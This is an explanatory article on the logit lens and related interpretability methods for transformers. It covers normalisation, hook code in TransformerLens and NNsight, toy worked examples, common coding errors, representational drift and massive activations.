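# Running a model's parts out of order: the logit lens and related readouts

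## The parts of a transformer and what running them out of order means

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text and computes, in a fixed series of steps, a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. Each step is carried out by a module, a part of the network with its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers sometimes run modules out of order by taking the numbers computed partway through and passing them to a module that would normally receive something else. The best-known example is the logit lens, which applies the network's last step, which turns numbers into scores for words, to results from the middle of the network.

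Running a model's parts out of order is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that field, opens its chapter on intermediate representations with the logit lens. An alternative is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as part of speech, from a layer's numbers. *Lenses* (Goswami and Bompilwar, 2024) points out that probing requires a separate probe for every layer and a set of labels chosen in advance. The logit lens needs neither because it uses a classifier already in the model, although training fitted that classifier to the final layer's numbers rather than those of earlier layers.

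### One token position from start to finish

The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257. The embedding module then looks up a vector for each token, here a list of 768 numbers, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that depends on the token's place in the text. (Many newer models drop this second vector and handle position inside the attention modules.) The sum, written h_0, is the starting state of the residual stream. The residual stream is the vector that the network keeps for each token position, and every later block adds to it.

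Next come the blocks, twelve of them in this model. A block contains two main modules. The attention module brings in information from other positions, and in a decoder-only model, the type that generates text from left to right, it can draw only on the current position and earlier ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Each of the two receives a normalised copy of the stream and adds its output to the stream itself:

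```
a_l = Attention_l( Norm(h_{l-1}), at this position and all earlier ones )
m_l = MLP_l( Norm(h_{l-1} + a_l) )
h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l
```

Here l is the number of the block, and h_l is the intermediate state after it. Each block only adds, so with L blocks in all, the final state is a running total:

```
h_L = h_l + (a_{l+1} + m_{l+1}) + ... + (a_L + m_L)
```

This holds for any l, so an intermediate state h_l is a partial sum of the final state h_L. That is the main reason to hope that a module fitted to h_L will also give sensible results on h_l. It may not, because a later block can add a vector that cancels what an earlier block added.

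The normalisation comes in two common forms. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm; many later models, Llama among them, use RMSNorm.

```
LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β
RMSNorm(x)   = γ ⊙ x / √(mean of x² + ε)
```

The symbols μ and σ² stand for the mean and variance of the entries of x, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The vectors γ and β are learned weights, and ε is a tiny constant (0.00001 in GPT-2) that prevents division by zero. For example, let x = (4, 2, 0, −2), with every entry of γ equal to one and β equal to zero. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 1, and divides by √5, which gives about (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34). RMSNorm divides by √6 and gives about (1.63, 0.82, 0, −0.82). Multiplying x by ten first would leave both results the same, apart from the tiny effect of ε. Normalisation evens out differences in length between states but not differences in direction, and γ and β keep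 the values learned for one particular place in the network.

After the last block comes the output head, which consists of a final normalisation followed by the unembedding matrix W_U. In GPT-2 this matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, or logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

```
logits = W_U · Norm_final(h_L)
p_i    = exp(logit_i) / Σ_j exp(logit_j)
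```

Only the differences between logits affect the model's prediction. An early guide to NNsight, a Python library for working inside neural networks, includes an example of this, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *nnsight*. GPT-2 processes the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the top token is still "Paris" even though the logits displayed for the last position all lie between −102 and −111.

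### Why a wrong call raises no error

All thirteen states of GPT-2, from h_0 to h_12, have the same width of 768. So does everything that a block writes to the stream. TransformerLens, another Python library for interpretability work, stores all these vectors under common names, and according to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), an annotated copy of its source code, a single shape covers the stream before, within and after each block, the outputs of attention modules and MLPs, the embeddings and the normalised copies. The software that runs the model checks shapes and nothing else. Any block, and the output head too, will accept any of these vectors and return numbers that look perfectly ordinary. (A few internal quantities do have other sizes. The key and value vectors inside a GPT-2 attention head have 64 entries, and the output head would reject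 one of those with an error message.)

An earlier block's output has the right shape for the head, but its statistics may differ from those of the final state. The Tuned Lens trains a correction for each layer because, according to its documentation, representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from one layer to the next. A made-up example with two numbers instead of 768 shows what a rotation can do. Suppose W_U scores "cat" by the first number and "dog" by the second, and the final state for "cat" is (3, 1). If an earlier block holds the same content rotated by ninety degrees, as (−1, 3), the head returns "dog" by a margin of 4, compared with 2 for "cat" in the final state.

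### Out-of-order application

Running a model's parts out of order means computing M(h), where M is a module and h is a state of a kind that M never received in training. In the normal forward pass (one complete run from embedding to logits), M gets its input from somewhere else. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error of the model's final predictions, and in ordinary training those predictions never depend on M(h), so nothing pushes M(h) towards a meaningful value. It may still have one, but this has to be tested separately for each model and layer.

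Running a module out of order can be a side computation or an intervention, depending on what the researcher does with the result. In a side computation, the researcher calculates M(h) and examines it without changing the forward pass. In an intervention, the researcher writes the result back into the forward pass, so every later module works from the altered value and the model's output may change. A side computation can show that M extracts something from h, but an intervention is a more direct way to test whether the model uses it.

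An intervention can keep a model's parts in their usual order. The same NNsight guide gives an example that takes the token embeddings of "Madison square garden is located in the city of New" and writes them over the embeddings of a second prompt made of ten underscores. GPT-2 continues the underscores with "York City". The vectors came from the embedding module and went where embeddings normally go, so the first block received the kind of input it had in training. Replacing a state in one run with a state from another is called activation patching, and it keeps the modules in order when the two states are at the same depth. If the vectors had come from block 9 and gone in at block 1, the intervention would also have run the modules out of order.

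### Four kinds of reuse

The simplest option, called the logit lens, is to apply the output head to an intermediate state. This shows which token the model would predict if it stopped after block l. Feeding h_l to the head gives exactly the same logits as a forward pass in which all the later blocks add zero, as follows from the formula for the running total.

The output head can also be applied to vectors that are only part of a state. An attention module's output a_l has the right width, and so does the column of weights that a single MLP neuron adds to the stream when it is active. Multiplying such a vector by the unembedding matrix W_U shows which tokens that component makes more or less likely. For a neuron's weights, this requires no input text. The method works because, leaving the final normalisation aside, W_U · h_L is the sum of W_U · h_0, every W_U · a_l and every W_U · m_l. The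 normalisation complicates the arithmetic because it divides by a quantity that depends on the whole sum.

A state can also go back into the model as input instead of forward to the head. Goswami and Bompilwar describe a version of this called Patchscopes. The researcher takes the state at the token "UK" after, say, layer 4, writes a second prompt with a placeholder in it, puts the state in the placeholder's position and lets the model generate text. In their example, the continuation identifies the UK as a country. The description the model produces from the state can be a whole phrase, whereas the logit lens only ranks single tokens. But Goswami and Bompilwar note that when the text makes no sense, it is hard to tell whether the problem is in the model that supplied the state, the model that received it or the second prompt.

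The last kind leaves the head in place and skips, repeats or swaps whole blocks. The model can still run because each block adds its output to whatever stream it receives. The final output shows how much the model's predictions depend on each block being in its usual place. These experiments intervene on the forward pass, whereas the logit lens is nearly always a side computation that leaves it unchanged.

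### How researchers do it in code

Most of these models run in PyTorch, a programming framework that lets users attach hooks to a network. A hook is a function that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen module finishes its work. TransformerLens adds fixed names for the places where a hook can go, so that "blocks.5.hook_resid_post" means the residual stream after the sixth block (counting starts at zero). Two short hooks show the difference between looking and changing:

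```
def read(h, hook):
    readouts.append(model.unembed(model.ln_final(h)))

def erase(h, hook):
    return torch.zeros_like(h)

model.run_with_hooks(prompt,
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.hook_resid_post", read)])
```

According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, a hook that returns nothing leaves the value unchanged, while a hook that returns a vector of the same shape replaces it. So `read` is a side computation, and it runs out of order because it calls the output head on h_6. Using `erase` instead would be an intervention that wipes out the stream at that point. Editing h in place, by assigning new numbers to its entries, is also an intervention even if the hook returns nothing, because it overwrites the values that the next block receives.

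NNsight does the same job without hooks. Its makers run the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a platform that gives researchers access to the insides of models too large for their own machines. The user opens a "trace" and writes ordinary Python about values that the model has yet to compute:

```
with model.trace("The capital of Peru is"):
    h = model.transformer.h[5].output
    logits = model.lm_head(model.transformer.ln_f(h)).save()
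```

Reading `.output` gives the value, and assigning to it changes what the model computes from there on. The documentation page for NDIF's *nnsight* has a similar example, labelled "Apply modules out of order", with a note that it decodes a middle layer. But the code runs the modules in their normal order, applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to the output of the last block, so the answer "Paris" is GPT-2's own prediction. Changing the index from −1 to, say, 5 makes it a real logit lens.

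The order of the lines in a trace also matters, because the library runs the user's code alongside the forward pass. NDIF tells users to write each step in the order it happens in the model. This rule applies to values the model computes during the forward pass. A call such as `model.lm_head(...)` uses an input that the user supplies, so it can come as soon as that input exists. The trace can stop early if the later blocks aren't needed, which NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices* estimates often makes the work two to five times faster. For rearranging blocks, NNsight has a `skip()` function, and Butanium's *NNsight Utils*, a collection of helper functions, can skip layers 2 to 5 in one line.

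Small choices in such code change the numbers. The module that libraries call `lm_head` is usually just the unembedding matrix, without the final normalisation. Calvin University's teaching notebook, *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, applies that module directly to whichever of thirteen states the student picks. Skipping the normalisation can change the order of the tokens as well as the scale of the logits, because γ stretches some coordinates more than others. TransformerLens applies the final normalisation to every intermediate state, computing the mean and variance afresh each time. Users can include or omit the bias, a constant that some models add to each logit, and the library treats both options as valid.

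The library's demonstration uses a model with eight blocks and a width of 64, and the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the". After the embedding alone, 4,442 tokens score higher than "road". After each of the eight blocks, the number is 382, 982, 1,160, 408, 145, 78, 387 and 6. The ranking of "road" does not improve steadily. The seventh block pushes it down about 300 places, and the eighth brings it almost to the top. The demonstration omits the bias, so even the last figure may not match the model's actual ranking.

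## The logit lens: applying the output head to intermediate states

The logit lens runs a model's last step early. A researcher picks a block l and a token position, takes the intermediate state h_l, applies the final normalisation once, multiplies by the unembedding matrix W_U and applies softmax:

```
logits_l = W_U · Norm_final(h_l)
p_l      = softmax(logits_l)
```

The result, p_l, has one probability for every token in the vocabulary. Repeating the calculation for every block gives a series of distributions, the last of which, p_L, is the model's real prediction. The name "logit lens" comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by nostalgebraist on the forum LessWrong. *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) automates the same calculation for Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, two newer model families with publicly available weights.

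One forward pass supplies all the states, so the method is practical even for very large models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used it on Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B. They added a vector to the residual stream, asked the model whether it detected an injected "thought", and captured the stream at each layer with hooks. They then used the final normalisation and W_U from the published weights to compute the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at every layer from the injection onwards. Researchers can also take readings inside a block. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, reads the stream twice per block, once before the attention module and once before the MLP.

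### What the formula leaves out

Because the state is a running total, p_l is the prediction the model would make if every later block added nothing. This prediction can miss information the model already holds. The state may contain information that affects the prediction only after a later module processes it, and other token positions may contain information that attention has not yet moved to this one. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) writes out the equations for the lens and for the full model, but goes further than they support when it concludes that the lens shows what the model "knows" at layer l, independently of later layers.

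Whether the logit lens matches a model whose later blocks add nothing also depends on where the normalisation sits. GPT-2 and Llama have a pre-norm design, in which each module normalises only its own copy of the stream. In the older post-norm design, the network normalises the stream after every addition, so the final state is not a plain sum of the modules' outputs. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adapts the lens to a post-norm network, the chess program Leela, by setting the output of all later modules to zero but keeping the later normalisations, without their biases. Leela's output head takes the states of all 64 squares together and scores chess moves instead of tokens, so each readout is a ranking of moves.

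### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose a model has a width of two and a vocabulary of three tokens. Its final normalisation is RMSNorm with a gain γ of one, and the rows of its unembedding matrix are (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "London" and (−1, −1) for "the". After the second-to-last block, the state is (3, 4).

The root mean square of 3 and 4 is √12.5, or about 3.54, and dividing by it gives (0.85, 1.13). Each logit is the product of this vector with one row of the matrix: 0.85 for "Paris", 1.13 for "London" and −1.98 for "the". The last block then adds (5, 0), which makes the state (8, 4), and the same steps give logits of 1.26, 0.63 and −1.90. Softmax turns the two sets of logits into these probabilities:

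| State | After normalisation | "Paris" | "London" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0.85, 1.13) | 41.9% | 55.6% | 2.5% |
| (8, 4) | (1.26, 0.63) | 63.5% | 33.8% | 2.7% |

The model predicts "Paris", but the lens shows "London" in the lead one block earlier.

The last block didn't change the second coordinate, the only one that contributes to the logit for "London". That logit still fell from 1.13 to 0.63, because the state vector became longer and the normalisation divided by a larger number. So a token's logit can fall between two layers of a real model even if no module subtracted from that token's direction. This example also doesn't show that the 4 in the second coordinate represented London. A later module might have used that coordinate as a sign of something else, such as the answer being a city.

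### Displays and measures

Researchers usually show the results as a heatmap, with layers along one axis and token positions along the other. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens* that each cell conventionally contains the most probable token, and its colour represents one number, such as probability, rank or entropy. Their tool, which runs the lens in a web browser for people without a machine learning background, puts positions in rows and layers in columns. In nostalgebraist's plots, the text runs along the bottom and the layers are stacked above it.

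Each position has its own prediction of the next token, so a cell should be compared with the token that follows in the text, not with the one that labels its row or column. The thirteen philosophy graduate students at a workshop on the lens held by Lincroft and colleagues found this confusing. The top token in a cell may not be a plausible next word at all. In an example from *PatchLens*, the state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at layer 20, but in a sentence like "The Eiffel Tower is in", the word after "Tower" is "is". The readout shows something associated with the tower, even though W_U was trained to predict the next word.

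The top token is the easiest thing to read, but it doesn't show how close the other tokens were. In the toy model it switches from "London" to "Paris", which hides the fact that "Paris" already had 41.9% before the switch. A common alternative is to track the rank of one chosen token through the layers. *interpreting GPT* tracks the model's own final answer, whether or not it is correct. Tracking the correct answer instead gives a different curve wherever the model is wrong.

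Two other measures use the whole distribution:

```
entropy(p) = −Σ_i p_i · log(p_i)
KL(p ‖ q)  = Σ_i p_i · log(p_i / q_i)
```

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. In the toy model, it is about 1.13 bits for the earlier state and 1.08 bits for the later one. The highest possible value is 1.58 bits for three tokens and 15.6 bits for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. Entropy doesn't depend on which token is most likely, so a layer that puts 99% on the wrong token can have entropy as low as one that puts 99% on the right token.

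The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions, here the final distribution p and the layer's distribution q. It is zero when they match and grows quickly when the layer gives a very low probability to tokens that the final distribution favours. In the toy model, KL(final ‖ earlier) is 0.142 bits, and swapping the two distributions gives 0.146. The difference is tiny here, but it can be very large when one distribution puts nearly all its probability on a single token.

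### The 2020 observations on GPT-2

nostalgebraist worked with the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, 48 blocks and a width of 1,600. GPT-2 uses one matrix at both ends: it looks up token vectors in it at the start and multiplies by its transpose at the end. A commenter doubted this, because Hugging Face's code gives the two matrices different names, and nostalgebraist pointed to the lines in OpenAI's original code where the same variable appears twice. He already knew that this matrix could translate between vectors and tokens at the first layer and at the last. The experiment in *interpreting GPT* was to try it on the vectors in between.

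His main example was a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the earliest layers, the top tokens often made no sense. In later layers they tended to be the right kind of word, and later still they approached the final prediction, though some positions skipped one of these phases. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", a middle layer's top token was "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", and later layers changed it to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the readout changed from "million" to a comma. The abstract has "billion" there, so the readouts were approaching the model's final prediction rather than the correct token. By the middle of the network, the model's final top token usually ranked high already, even where it wasn't yet first.

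These were heatmaps of a few passages, with no averages over a large set of texts. They showed that intermediate states in this model could be readable, but not how often they are. nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because he expected the states to contain information that doesn't appear as token scores.

He was more surprised to find that the readout after the first block was already closer to the output than to the input. Each position starts with the vector of its own token and has to end with a prediction of the next one, so he had expected the layers to shift gradually from resembling the input to resembling the output. When he plotted the KL divergence from the final distribution, the readout moved smoothly towards the final prediction only after that first jump.

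This raised the question of how GPT-2 copies words. nostalgebraist gave it a text that uses the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeats it as far as "say". The model correctly predicted "plasma" again, but the word ranked low until the very last layers. In another test, a text repeated itself several times, and the repetition was still visible only in the upper half of the network. So the information needed for the copy must have been somewhere in the model while the readout at that position showed little sign of it.

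A commenter called Gurkenglas then pointed out a flaw in the reasoning about the input. KL divergence is not a distance, because it can change when the two distributions are swapped, and it can be large from A to C even when it is small from A to B and from B to C. The plots also exaggerated the first step. When the lens is applied to the input vector, almost all the probability falls on the input token and almost none on the token the model finally predicts, so the divergence from the final distribution is very large whatever the first block does.

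nostalgebraist added plots that used the input as the reference. For a distribution with all its probability on token t, KL(input ‖ layer) is simply −log of the probability that the layer gives to t, so these plots show how visible the original token still is. There was still a jump after the first block, but a far smaller one. The earlier plots had contained values so far above 30 that he cut off the colour scale there, and the new ones never reached 30. Input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000. How well they survived depended on the context, since three commas in the same passage followed quite different paths. The first "plasma" in the copying example survived strikingly well.

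He guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them. He had reason to doubt this, because in his own plots the pieces "G" and "PT" survived poorly even though the passage had not used the name before. The corrected finding is that the input token quickly loses its high rank in the readout. This is weaker than the original claim that the model discards the token.

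Another commenter found a paper on BERT, an earlier kind of language model, that had introduced essentially the same technique a few months before. The original logit lens differed slightly from the formula at the start of this section because it applied LayerNorm's subtraction and division but left out the learned γ and β. In May 2021 nostalgebraist published a notebook that covered models from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters and included a variant of the decoding step. He reported that the variant helped dramatically with some models.

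### Why it works at all

Training never applies the output head to h_l, so we need a reason to expect the result to make sense. nostalgebraist began with the counterexample of a network that computes exactly what GPT-2 does, except that each layer first rotates the vector it receives in some arbitrary way. A rotation loses no information, so the later layers can compensate for it and the predictions stay the same. But applying W_U to the intermediate vectors would give wrong results, as it did for the rotated "cat" state in the earlier example. A model can therefore make good predictions even if the output head can't decode its intermediate states.

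*interpreting GPT* gives two reasons why real transformers don't behave like this. One is the residual connection. A block adds its output to the stream, so it can leave the stream unchanged by adding zero, but rotating the state can require a large update. To turn the toy model's state (3, 4) by ninety degrees, into (−4, 3), a block would have to add (−7, −1), a vector about 1.4 times as long as the state. Training is therefore unlikely to produce a change of directions unless it improves the model's output.

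The other reason is weight decay, a common training rule that penalises the sum of the squared weights. Because the weights are squared, one large change is penalised more than many small ones that add up to it. If one block makes a change of size 10, the penalty is 100, but if ten blocks each make a change of size 1, the total penalty is 10. (The rule applies to the weights and not directly to the changes they produce, so the real penalties won't match these numbers.) This favours a model that works towards its prediction in small steps, so the states near the end should resemble the final one.

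Both arguments are plausible, but nostalgebraist did not test them, for instance by training a model without weight decay. They also give a better explanation of why neighbouring layers resemble each other than of why an early layer should resemble the last, because small rotations can add up. A block can rotate the state by two degrees by adding a vector only about 3% as long as the state, and 45 blocks that each did this in the same plane would rotate it by 90 degrees. Weight decay would favour spreading the rotation out in this way. When the lens fails, the main reason is that the model's directions do change over the layers.

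The sudden disappearance of the input also fitted badly with the idea that the model works in small steps. One commenter thought it natural, because training shapes the embedding to help predict the next word, and at the start that prediction rests on a single token, whereas the first block can draw on hundreds of words of context. nostalgebraist had considered a related idea, that the stream keeps "plasma" in the form of "the kind of word that comes after plasma". He doubted this because every layer has its own weights and would have to learn that translation separately. If the idea were right, the earliest readouts should also have looked like simple guesses made without context, but just as often they were nonsense such as "Garland".

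### Coding errors and how to catch them

One test exposes many mistakes. Applied to the state after the last block, the lens must reproduce the model's real output, because at that point it is the same calculation. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, a study of why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often uses a word that the prompt forbids, made this check for every prompt. In TransformerLens, for the smallest GPT-2, it takes four lines:

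```
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)
h_last = cache["blocks.11.hook_resid_post"]
lens = model.unembed(model.ln_final(h_last))
assert torch.allclose(lens, logits, atol=1e-4)
```

Both sides of a comparison should come from the same forward pass. Rana's main run used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that uses less memory than float32 but is less precise. Across 250 prompts, running the same prompt in different batches changed its next-token probabilities by a median of 0.003 and a maximum of 0.18. Rana used float32 for the checks.

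**Leaving out the normalisation.** *LLM Microscope* (2025) gives the lens as W_U · h_l, with no normalisation. Implemented as printed, the formula gives probabilities that depend on the length of the state vector. In the toy model, "Paris" would go from 27% to 98% instead of from 42% to 64%. If the stream grows from block to block, the readouts will make the model look far more confident than it is.

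A related error is to use one of a block's own normalisations instead of the final one, because their learned weights differ. *VISIT* (2023) applied the lens before and after the first normalisation inside GPT-2's blocks. Function words such as "the" and "not" lost the most probability, while content words such as "Microsoft" and "subsidiaries" gained the most. The choice of normalisation can therefore change what kind of word ranks highest.

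Applying RMSNorm twice can change which token the logit lens ranks first, because the second pass applies the learned gain again. With a gain of one, the second pass would change nothing. If γ in the toy model were (1.2, 1), one normalisation would make the state (3, 4) proportional to (3.6, 4), with "London" ahead, and a second would make it proportional to (4.32, 4), with "Paris" ahead. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* avoids this by normalising a state only if it is not already the output of a normalisation layer.

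The mistake is easy to make because of how libraries store states. Hugging Face's widely used library of open models can return a list called `hidden_states`, which holds the embeddings and then one entry per layer. According to the library's documentation page *Model outputs*, the last entry may not match the state that the model returns as its final one, because some models normalise or otherwise process the last state before returning it. In the library's GPT-2, the last of the thirteen entries has already gone through the final normalisation and the other twelve have not. Code that normalises all thirteen therefore normalises the last one twice, and is wrong only at that layer. Rana's first version contained an error of this kind, and Rana reran all the experiments after correcting it and several other faults.

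Code that normalises none of the thirteen states is correct only at the last layer, so it still passes the test. The fix is to collect the last block's raw output with a hook, as in the code above, and send it through the same function as every other state.

**Reading the wrong position.** A Hugging Face forum user ran the last-layer check on Llama 3.2 Vision 11B while trying to build early exit, in which a model stops at a middle layer to save time. In the main example from the user's post, *Outputs.hidden_states[0][-1] always returns the same logit regardless of the question*, every token shown matched the generated text except the first, which was the Chinese character 下 instead of "The".

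The likely cause is an indexing error in the user's code. For the first generated token, the library returns states for every position in the prompt, and the user took the first position instead of the last. In a decoder-only model, later tokens in the prompt can't influence that position, so its readout is the same for every question. For each later generated token, the library returns the state at only one position, so the error has no effect.

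The user had also written the normalisation by hand and subtracted the mean, as LayerNorm does, although Llama uses RMSNorm. The later tokens still matched, so agreement on the top token is a weak test. Comparing the whole vector of logits is safer.

**Forgetting a logit cap.** Some models limit their logits after the unembedding. Gemma 2, a family of open models that Google released in 2024, replaces each logit z with 30 · tanh(z / 30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. This soft-capping never changes the order of the tokens, so comparing top tokens won't reveal that the cap was left out, but it can change the probabilities a great deal. Logits of 40 and 36 become about 26.1 and 25.0, and the odds between the two tokens drop from 55:1 to about 3:1.

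**Counting only one spelling.** The last-layer check doesn't show whether the researcher is tracking the right token. In many vocabularies, "Paris" with a space before it and "Paris" without one are separate entries, and so are "yes" and "Yes". The curve for one can fall just because probability has moved to another. Lederman and Mahowald added up the probabilities of the versions with and without a leading space and with and without a capital, and for Qwen they included the Chinese equivalents. They summed probabilities because a sum of logits doesn't give the combined probability of the versions.

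**Multi-token answers.** The lens scores single tokens, but many answers are longer. Lincroft and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Researchers usually track the answer's first token, as Rana did, but that token can be ambiguous. One participant in the philosophy workshop tested for gender stereotypes with a list of word pairs that ended in "pilot:". Several intermediate readouts ranked "steward" highly, and the final layer ranked "co" first, presumably as the start of "copilot". When Lederman and Mahowald asked Llama 3.1 405B to name a fruit, its most probable first token, at 86%, was "P", which could begin the name of more than one fruit.

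Rana tested how much this mattered by repeating the main analyses on the 1,071 of 2,500 prompts whose answer was a single token in its preferred spelling. In the main comparison, the instruction lowered the forbidden word's probability less when the model broke the rule than when it obeyed. The difference was 0.63 on all prompts and 0.67 on the smaller set, so multi-token answers had not produced the result. A simpler precaution is to choose prompts that have one predictable single-token continuation. This can take a few attempts. Another workshop participant, who was looking for rhymes, had to rewrite a prompt because a more common word that didn't rhyme ranked first.

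## Why the output head misreads intermediate states

A logit lens readout can be wrong even when the code is correct, because training fits the output head only to final states. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured the resulting errors in several families of open models, with and without a trained correction for each layer.

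### Representational drift

A model can hold the same content in different directions at different layers. In the toy model from the previous section, the state (3, 4) gives "London" a probability of 55.6% and "Paris" 41.9%. Rotating this state clockwise by 90 degrees gives (4, −3), which has the same length, so the normalisation again divides by 3.54 and gives (1.13, −0.85). The logits are now 1.13 for "Paris", −0.85 for "London" and −0.28 for "the", giving probabilities of 72%, 10% and 18%.

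The rotation loses no information, but the output head now ranks "Paris" first, with more confidence than it gave "London" before. "Paris" is also the toy model's final prediction, so a researcher checking the readout against the final token would count this error as a success.

This change from layer to layer is called representational drift. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains why it can happen. The residual stream has no built-in set of directions, so each layer can store a concept in whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and only the last layers have to match W_U.

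Belrose and colleagues looked for drift in Pythia 12B, one of a family of models built for research, by comparing covariance matrices. A covariance matrix records how the coordinates of a state vary, separately and together, over many tokens. The measure of similarity between two such matrices was:

```
similarity(A, B) = Σ_ij A_ij · B_ij / (‖A‖ · ‖B‖)
```

Here ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. Suppose the states at one layer have a variance of 9 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, and the coordinates vary independently. A 90-degree rotation swaps the two variances, which lowers the similarity between the layers from 1 to (9·1 + 1·9) / 82, or 0.22.

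In Pythia 12B, two dimensions with extremely high variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison of covariances between layers. When Belrose and colleagues removed those two, they found that similarity fell smoothly the further apart two layers were. The covariance also often changed sharply at the final layer, which the output head is fitted to.

Covariance is only an indirect sign of drift. A rotation leaves the covariance matrix unchanged if the states vary equally in every direction, and the matrix can change without any rotation if a layer adds new information. A more direct test was to apply the correction trained for one layer to another. The less similar the two layers' covariances were, the worse the correction worked (rank correlation −0.78).

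*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares the input and output vectors of tokens in a version of OLMo-1B that has separate embedding and unembedding matrices. The average cosine similarity between a token's input vector and its output vector was 0.012, so the two were almost perpendicular. The best rotation of the whole space raised the average to 0.44, and the best linear map raised it to 0.57. A rotation therefore accounts for only part of the difference, so the toy example is a simplification.

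Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned a more recent model, Qwen3.5-4B, to have hidden behaviours, then extracted directions from the changes in its weights and decoded them into tokens. In 10 of 12 settings, a lens that uses gradients to estimate the effect of the later layers gave the target word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did. This is what one would expect if the later layers change the directions. But the gradient-based lens rarely gave a better rank when the researchers combined all the layers, because it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

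### Normalisation and very large activations

The final normalisation divides every coordinate by a number that depends on all of them, so one very large coordinate can shrink the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, by Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), reports such coordinates in many models. They call an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median of its hidden state. In Llama 2 7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. This model's massive activations appear suddenly at layer 2, stay almost constant until layer 30 and shrink in the last layers. The output head was therefore trained on final states in which these activations are smaller.

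A state in this model has 4,096 entries. If all of them were 0.2, the root mean square would also be 0.2, and RMSNorm (with a gain of one) would turn every entry into 1. If one entry were 2,622 instead, the root mean square would be about 41, so that entry would become 64 and each of the others 0.005. The readout would then depend mostly on W_U's weights for that one dimension, and very little on the text.

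*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proves a general version of this. The sensitivity of RMSNorm's output to its input is at most the largest entry of the gain γ divided by the input's root mean square. The paper uses this bound to explain how large activations affect training, but the bound also applies to the final normalisation in a logit lens.

Massive activations occur at only a few positions. In GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B they occur at the first token, and in Llama 2 7B they also occur at the first full stop or line break. They can therefore explain strange readouts only in those cells of a heatmap. Their values also carry almost no information about the text. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in Llama 2 7B, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, but when they used the average values instead, accuracy was 68.94%.

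In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single coordinate in the input to one MLP controls whether a token develops these values, and that the coordinate's position is fixed for each model. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), large values still appear briefly without that MLP, but they fade in deeper layers.

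Changing the architecture may not get rid of massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel used only for decoding the answer. Massive activations formed in that channel too.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) argues that a coordinate can grow very large with little effect on the next block, because each block normalises its input. This is true if the whole state grows in proportion. If only one coordinate grows, the direction of the state also changes. In the Llama 2 example, normalisation then made all the other entries about 200 times smaller.

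Some dimensions are unusually large at many positions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) call these rogue dimensions in *All Bark and No Bite*. In GPT-2 and three other models of that period, between one and five dimensions dominated the cosine similarity between states, and in two layers of XLNet a single dimension contributed more than 99% of it. But when Timkey and van Schijndel set dimensions to zero one at a time, the ones that dominated similarity were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions. So a dimension can make up most of a state's length and still have a modest effect on the output.

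The final normalisation's learned gain can compensate for a dimension that is always large in the final state. The same gain may be wrong for an earlier layer, where that dimension has a different size. Suppose the first coordinate of the toy model's final states were always very large and training had set its gain to 0.1. At the earlier state (3, 4), where the first coordinate is an ordinary size, this gain would reduce the logit for "Paris" from 0.85 to 0.08.

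Dimensions with large values don't by themselves make the logit lens fail. GPT-2 has both massive activations and rogue dimensions, yet the lens works fairly well on it.

### Bias towards particular tokens

The logit lens can also favour some tokens regardless of the text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities for each token over many texts, did the same for the model's final probabilities, and calculated the KL divergence between the two averages. Averaging before comparing separates bias from uncertainty. Suppose a model predicts A with certainty at half of all positions and B with certainty at the other half. A layer that always gives A and B 50% each is uncertain but has no bias, since its averages match the model's, while a layer that always gives A 90% and B 10% has a bias of 0.74 bits.

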